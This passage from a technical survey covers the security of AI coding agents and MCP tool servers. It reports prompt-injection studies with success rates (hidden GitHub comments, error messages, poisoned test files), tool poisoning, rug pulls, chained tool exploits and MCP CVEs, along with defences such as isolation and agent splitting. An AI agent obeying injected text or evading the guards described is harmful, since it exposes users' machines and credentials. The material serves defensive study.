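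On GitHub, the hidden instructions often sit in HTML comments, which the site does not display. Removing those comments stopped all the attacks in the replay experiment, but also removed legitimate hidden instructions to agents. Without this defence, the attacks failed against four of the five models and succeeded about one time in five against the other, a small, fast model, mostly when it was sorting new issues. In September 2025, *"Your AI, My Shell"* reported success rates of 66.9% to 84.1% against the code editor Cursor. The difference between the two studies' success rates does not measure progress in the models, because the 2025 researchers wrote their own attacks, while the 2026 study used attacks that it had found.

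### Error messages and debugger output

In *CARI* (2026), Fu, Wu and colleagues tested whether the location of malicious text matters by giving agents identical text in three places. They made 45 attempts for each combination of place and model, and kept the tasks and the rest of the set-up the same.

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
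| An existing log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned by the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Agents may follow error messages so readily because these messages often explain what to do next. Test failures and debugger output also reach an agent as results of its own actions. The experiment used a web service in a small to-do application, so the rates it measured may not apply to debuggers.

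Commercial agents resisted attacks better than the simple research harness but were still vulnerable. Across ten kinds of attack, the success rate was 61.3% on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both blocked every attempt to change file permissions until the researchers made the message vaguer. After that, 46.7% of attempts succeeded on Codex and 40.0% on Claude Code.

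Fu and colleagues then tried two defences in the system prompt. A general warning about unsafe tool output left the attack success rate at 94.7% for Sonnet and 66.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. A strict list of forbidden operations reduced the rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate tasks. The forbidden operations, such as installing a package or reading a configuration file, are often part of normal development.

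### When analysis runs the code

The second route is to run malicious code, which does not depend on persuading the model. *LivePI* (2026) describes a malicious package whose code runs as soon as a program imports it. A filter that inspects prompts cannot stop this, because the harmful step happens in the program.

In August, *Beyond the Payload* (2026) measured attacks hidden in project files. An agent either set up a project with a poisoned configuration file or ran a poisoned test file. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, then how often the agent alerted the user.

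| Agent and model | Set up the project | Run the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0%, 33.3% | 51.3%, 10.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0%, 32.5% | 45.0%, 2.5% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1%, 20.0% | 11.8%, 2.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6%, 38.9% | 12.5%, 7.5% |

GPT-5.4 was more than four times as vulnerable to the poisoned test in Codex as in OpenCode, so the harness matters as well as the model. Agents rarely raised an alert about the test file, although running tests is one of their most common actions.

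Attackers can also target dependency installation. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) considers an attacker who edits only a project's setup instructions, so that the agent installs the wrong package even though the repository contains no malicious code. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, reports a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security programme in which Claude Code tried to fix an error in a clean repository and ended up running an attack hidden in a DNS record.

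Some static analysers also run project code, even though static analysis doesn't require it. CodeQL can build a C or C++ project to observe how the compiler handles it, and the Rust language server normally runs a project's build scripts. Joern and Tree-sitter parse C source files without building the project, which makes them safer for a first look at untrusted code. But a parser can have exploitable bugs, and skipping the build may leave the analyser without generated files or the right compiler settings.

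GDB can change variables, call functions in the paused program and run shell commands on its host machine, so an MCP tool that accepts any GDB command is close to a full shell. An agent can also mislead itself by changing the program's state. If it sets `width` to 8 on line 18 of the dash-drawing program, the overflow disappears, although the code has not changed. A server can offer separate tools for reading variables and setting breakpoints and leave out commands that write memory, but then the agent cannot test a fix inside the paused program.

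### Isolating the machine

The main defence against hostile code is to run it on a disposable machine with no network connection and no passwords, access keys or personal files. Without a network, the program cannot send out stolen data or fetch further instructions. The 0DIN attack, for example, relied on an internet lookup.

The whole harness has to run inside the isolated machine. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports eight flaws that Manifold Security found in seven command-line agents. A project that arrives as a zip file or shared folder can contain a Git setting that names a program for Git to run. When the agents called Git at startup to see which files had changed, the program ran outside their sandboxes and without the user's approval. In Claude Code, it ran before the user had agreed to trust the project. SafeDep's *Config Files That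 Run Code* describes a worm that used the same general weakness in seven tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and the package manager npm. These tools' configuration files can start commands automatically.

Running code in isolation limits what the agent can learn. Without a network, the agent can't download missing dependencies, and code that handles successful web responses never runs, as in the Sublist3r experiment. Some malware, such as Skynet, also looks for signs of a virtual machine, so seeing no malicious behaviour in one doesn't show that the program is harmless.

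### Separating reading from acting

Text from the analysed program can still reach the model through tool results even when the program is isolated. The harness can limit the harm by splitting the work between two agents. One reads the untrusted material with query tools only, and the other has the shell but never sees the material. If hostile text misleads the first agent, the worst that agent can do is return a wrong answer.

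This works only if the subagent's answer is narrow. A file name, a line number and a verdict from a fixed list leave little room for hidden instructions, but a free-text summary can pass them to the acting agent. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment, a rule rejected the false claims in the structured part of each report, but the free-text answer repeated them in all 32 cases. The final version therefore built its reports only from claims that had passed the rule. As with any subagent, the acting agent doesn't see the details it would need to question the verdict.

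Read-only tools limit damage in a similar way, but a tool that seems harmless can still save lasting changes. Agents can save function names and comments in Ghidra or angr, and a later session may reuse them as if they were correct. In eight of 16 drafts, Santos-Grueiro's models tried to store an unproven claim as confirmed. The system saved all of them as hypotheses and recorded their sources.

User confirmation works best for rare and visible actions, such as sending a file to an unfamiliar address. An MCP server can ask for it with an `input_required` result, and many harnesses ask before running a command. But a request to run the tests looks the same whether or not someone has tampered with a test file, and the Git flaws show that damage can occur before the user is asked. A user who approves dozens of routine commands a day is also unlikely to read each one closely, so a harness should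 ask only about actions that the isolated machine cannot contain.

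## Can the tool server be trusted?

The MCP server that connects an agent to an analyser is itself a program, often written by a stranger. It can mislead the model through the text it supplies, and an ordinary bug in it can give an attacker access to the developer's machine. A survey of the official server registry in August 2026 found no openly malicious tool descriptions, but about 7% of the servers had code that could expose them to outsiders. Serious bugs have also turned up in servers for reverse engineering and code navigation.

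### Why an analysis server is a good target

An analysis server has to read the project's source code, which may be confidential. Some servers also start other programs. A debugging server runs the program under test, and CodeQL may run the project's build. Analysis servers often run on a developer's machine, which also holds access keys and may be able to publish software.

Tool descriptions do not limit what the server's process can do. `find_taint_paths` returns only a list of paths, but the server behind it can open any file the user can. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client, and recommends starting them in a sandbox. An isolated machine therefore protects against a bad server as well as hostile code, provided the server runs inside it.

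### Instructions hidden in a tool definition

Tool poisoning means putting instructions to the model in a tool's definition. For example, the description of `find_taint_paths` could contain an instruction to include the contents of a private file in one of the arguments. The harness puts the definition in the prompt, so those instructions can influence the model even if it never calls the tool.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched for such text in the official MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. It fetched source code for 14,353 of them and looked for patterns such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, hide actions from the user or read credential files. It found none, and puts the upper limit at about 0.03% of servers. That limit is too low, because the scanner found tool descriptions to check in only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Applying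 the same formula to those 4,238 repositories gives about 0.09%, which is still a small share. The patterns would also miss disguised instructions.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). The study that reported zero used different detectors on a different collection of servers, so the difference does not show that poisoning has disappeared.

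### Definitions that change after approval

After a user approves a server based on its tool definitions, the server can return different ones the next time the client requests the list. Security researchers call this a rug pull when the change is malicious. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* points out that the operator of a remote server can change descriptions at any time, while a local server changes only when the user installs a new version. Few users check what an update changed.

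Kraishan compared the published versions of the 8,900 registry servers with more than one version. Of these servers, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change left every identifier the same, so a client would not detect it. Many of these changes were probably harmless, since 36.4% of the servers had edited their description.

A more worrying finding is that 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry name but moved their remote endpoint to a different host. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but a client cannot tell a routine move from a takeover. The registry does not store tool definitions, so the study could not measure how often they changed.

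### One server's text and another server's tools

An agent may use several servers at once, and the model reads all their tool definitions in one prompt. A server for formatting documentation could describe its tool in a way that leads the model to send it the results of every taint query, even though the taint server works correctly.

*Les Dissonances* (2025), cited in *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), showed that tool descriptions can redirect an agent's work or leak information between tools. The large scan in *Agent Smith in Action* covered only combinations of tools within a single server, so it does not show how common the problem is between servers. The simplest precaution is to connect only the servers that a task needs, which also saves tokens.

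### Scanning ten thousand servers

In November 2026, Zha and colleagues published the largest study of how tools combine. Their system, SCAN-MCP, applies program analysis to the servers themselves. It assumes that each server is honest and looks for harm that someone could do by calling its tools. In one example, a server has a tool that runs shell commands but refuses dangerous ones, and another that writes files. The filter checks only the text of a command, not the contents of the files it runs, so someone could write a forbidden command to a file and then run that file.

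An ordinary call graph cannot show this, because neither tool calls the other and the model connects them only at run time. SCAN-MCP looks for such connections in four steps:

1. It finds the function that implements each tool. A language model proposes the match, and ordinary code checks it against the source.
2. It uses Tree-sitter to collect that function and the local functions it calls.
3. A model lists where untrusted input enters each tool and which dangerous operations the tool performs. For every pair of tools, it also judges whether one could feed or enable the other.
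4. Fixed rules discard chains that lack untrusted input or a dangerous operation, or that involve more than four tools. A model then drafts a test for each remaining candidate.

Zha and colleagues collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, 31% of which involved a chain of tools. The reports are unconfirmed, so they do not measure how many servers are vulnerable.

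To check the reports, the researchers ran the 150 that came from a sample of 100 servers on isolated machines. In 124 cases (83%), the predicted effect occurred. They confirmed 19 of the 20 chain reports, and running only the last tool in each of those 19 chains never produced the effect. Other scanners did worse on the same 100 servers:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
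| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model reading the repository | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

Removing the slicing step cut SCAN-MCP's precision to 21%. Removing its filters cut precision to 32% but yielded 44 more confirmed flaws, so the filters had discarded about a quarter of the real flaws the system could find.

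The 83% may not hold for large servers, because the sample included no reports from servers with at least 50 tools, which produced 31% of all chain reports. A confirmed report also shows only that an effect occurred, and the effect may be intended. One of the paper's case studies is a terminal server that runs any command it receives, which may be what its users want. In another, a browser-automation tool could upload a private file to a hostile website. The vendor first considered the report out of scope, then patched the behaviour about two weeks later.

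### How common are ordinary flaws?

Most other studies of the ecosystem used simpler methods on different collections of servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined registry entries without contacting any servers. *Exposed by Design* tested live servers on the internet, using a tool with 34 test modules.

| Study | What it examined | Method | Result |
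|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Static analysis | 7.2% with general vulnerabilities |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 entries in six registries | Text patterns | 833 vulnerable servers |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 running servers, July 2026 | Live tests | 68 reportable flaws |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers, August 2026 | Text patterns | About 7.6% with a serious weakness, after correction |

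The similarity between Hasan and colleagues' 7.2% and Kraishan's 7.6% doesn't show that security stayed the same for a year, because the two studies counted different things. Kraishan warns that differences between published figures may come from the detectors as much as from the servers.

The census shows how much a detector matters. Kraishan checked 42 reports by hand for each type of weakness that the scanner found:

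| Weakness | Real, out of 42 | Share of servers, raw | Share of servers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without authentication | 30 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 39 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Command injection | 7 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

In command injection, an attacker's input ends up in a command that the server runs. A text pattern can find the line that runs the command, but checking whether outside input reaches that line usually takes data-flow analysis. A setting that disables authentication, by contrast, is visible on a single line. One person labelled all the samples, and the scanner read at most 40 files per repository, so the corrected figures are rough.

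In the live test, 91.8% of the 414 servers lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to log in and grant limited access. That figure overstates the risk, because a server that only provides public documentation may not need a login. The 68 flaws are more serious, and include database queries that an attacker could alter and path traversal, where a crafted name leads a server to files outside its permitted folder. The test covered only servers on the public internet, so it is weak evidence about a local analyser that communicates over stdio.

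### Flaws in developers' own tools

MCP Inspector is a program for testing MCP servers, so people who build analysis servers are likely to have it installed. It has a browser interface and a local proxy that starts servers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) explains that the proxy did not check who sent it requests, so an attacker's request could run a command on the developer's machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed this in June 2025. Tenable, which discovered the flaw, counted more than 38,000 downloads of the tool per week.

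The program mcp-remote connects local applications to remote servers. During login, the server tells the client which web address to open. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), mcp-remote did not handle this address safely, so a malicious server could use it to run commands on the user's machine. SecurityBrief UK reports that version 0.1.16 contains a fix, and that the flaw was easiest to exploit on Windows, where mcp-remote opened addresses through PowerShell. The Model Context Protocol now requires clients to reject anything other than an ordinary web address and forbids them to open addresses through a shell.

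radare2-mcp, a server that gives agents access to the open-source reverse-engineering toolkit radare2, had a similar problem in 2026. The server filtered out dangerous commands, but OSV's *CVE-2026-6942* (2026) reports that certain special characters got past the filter and allowed an attacker to run shell commands. Version 1.7.0 fixed it. Checking arguments by type is safer than filtering them, because an address that must be a number cannot contain a shell command. This matters especially for reverse engineering, because the model that writes the arguments may have just read hostile text in a binary.

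Path traversal has also affected analysis software outside MCP. OSV's *CVE-2026-52756* (2026) describes a network service in Ghidra's debugger that used unchecked names from clients to access files. An MCP server that accepts a project path has to check that path, for example by allowing only directories the user has chosen.

### Localhost and bearer tokens

A server that listens only on localhost, the machine's own internal address, cannot receive direct connections from other computers, but web pages in the user's browser can still reach it. In a DNS rebinding attack, an attacker changes a website's domain name to point to the visitor's own machine, so the browser treats the local server as part of that website. The usual fix is for the server to reject requests addressed to an unexpected host name.

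Serena, the MCP server that wraps language servers, lacked this check in its web dashboard, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-49471 Detail*. A malicious web page could write to the notes that the agent keeps between sessions. The agent, which could run shell commands, might later follow those notes. Version 1.5.2 fixed the flaw.

MCP's own libraries had the same weakness. GitLab notes that the Python library left DNS rebinding protection off by default until version 1.23.0, and RustSec's *DNS rebinding vulnerability in rmcp Streamable HTTP server transport* describes a check missing from the Rust library before version 1.4.0. Updating a library is not always enough. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81095* described a server called pg-aiguide whose library included the protection but whose code never turned it on.

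angr's graphical interface shows the trade-off. Its MCP server listens on localhost and requires no authentication by default, which suits a machine where the user trusts every program. The user can require a bearer token, a secret string that clients must send with each request. A web page or another user's program would then need to know the token. A malicious program running under the same account might still read it from the agent's configuration file. A stdio server avoids the problem of web pages because it opens no network port.

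### Authorization in the July 2026 specification

Remote servers need to know who is calling. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out an optional login procedure for HTTP servers, based on OAuth. For a remote taint analyser, it works like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to the authorization server that handles its logins.
2. The client opens a login page in the user's browser and specifies which MCP server it wants to use.
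3. The user approves, and the client receives a token that is valid only for that MCP server.
4. The client repeats the request with the token and includes it in every later request.

The server must reject tokens issued for other services and must not pass the client's token on to another service. A token can also carry limited permissions. An analysis server could define one permission for reading results and another for running programs, and ask the user for the second only when the agent needs it.

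The July 2026 specification tightened this procedure. A client that uses many servers may deal with several authorization servers, and a malicious one could try to obtain a login code issued by an honest one. Clients must now check the issuer's name whenever the reply includes it. But an authorization server may still leave the name out, and the client then proceeds unless that server has announced that it sends the name. Clients must also store their credentials separately for each issuer. The specification deprecates an older method that let clients register automatically with any authorization server. Clients should instead identify themselves through a document at a web address they control.

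Logins also let a server tie each handle to a user, and the Model Context Protocol forbids servers from accepting a handle alone as proof of identity.

Authorization lets the server identify the user, but it doesn't establish whether the server's code is safe or its tool descriptions are truthful. It doesn't apply to stdio servers, which get any credentials they need from their environment.

### Pinning, registries, gateways and scanners

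Pinning means fixing the exact version of a package, along with a hash of its contents, so that a changed package won't install without approval. A client can treat tool definitions the same way, by storing a hash of each tool's name, description and schema and asking the user again if any of these change. Kraishan also recommends pinning the host of a remote server. But a remote server can change its behaviour without changing its definitions or its host. Pinning also keeps old bugs, so someone has to review and install updates. A user who pinned radare2-mcp 1.6.0, for example, would still have the command-injection flaw.

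The registry could make those reviews easier. Kraishan proposes that it store every version of the tool definitions, publish the differences in machine-readable form, and require new consent when a server moves to another host. GitHub stars are a poor substitute for a review, since 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers had a high-severity finding before correction, compared with 11.1% of all scanned servers.

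A gateway is a server that sits between an organisation's agents and all the MCP servers they use. It can allow only approved servers, record calls and compare tool definitions with the approved ones. It also concentrates risk, because it may hold credentials for many services. Model Context Protocol warns about gateways that log in to another service under one shared identity. If the service remembers that a user has approved the gateway, an attacker's client may get access without a new approval. The gateway therefore has to get the user's consent for each client separately. A local stdio server bypasses the gateway unless the organisation routes it through one. The ecosystem studies did not measure how much gateways reduce attacks.

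Scanners can check a server before anyone installs it, but many of their reports are false. They also need the source code, which Kraishan could not obtain for 33.7% of the registry. Kraishan suggests letting the more reliable checks, such as those for dependencies without a fixed version, block a release automatically. Reports of command injection should first go through data-flow analysis, so that a person reviews only the cases where outside input can reach the command.
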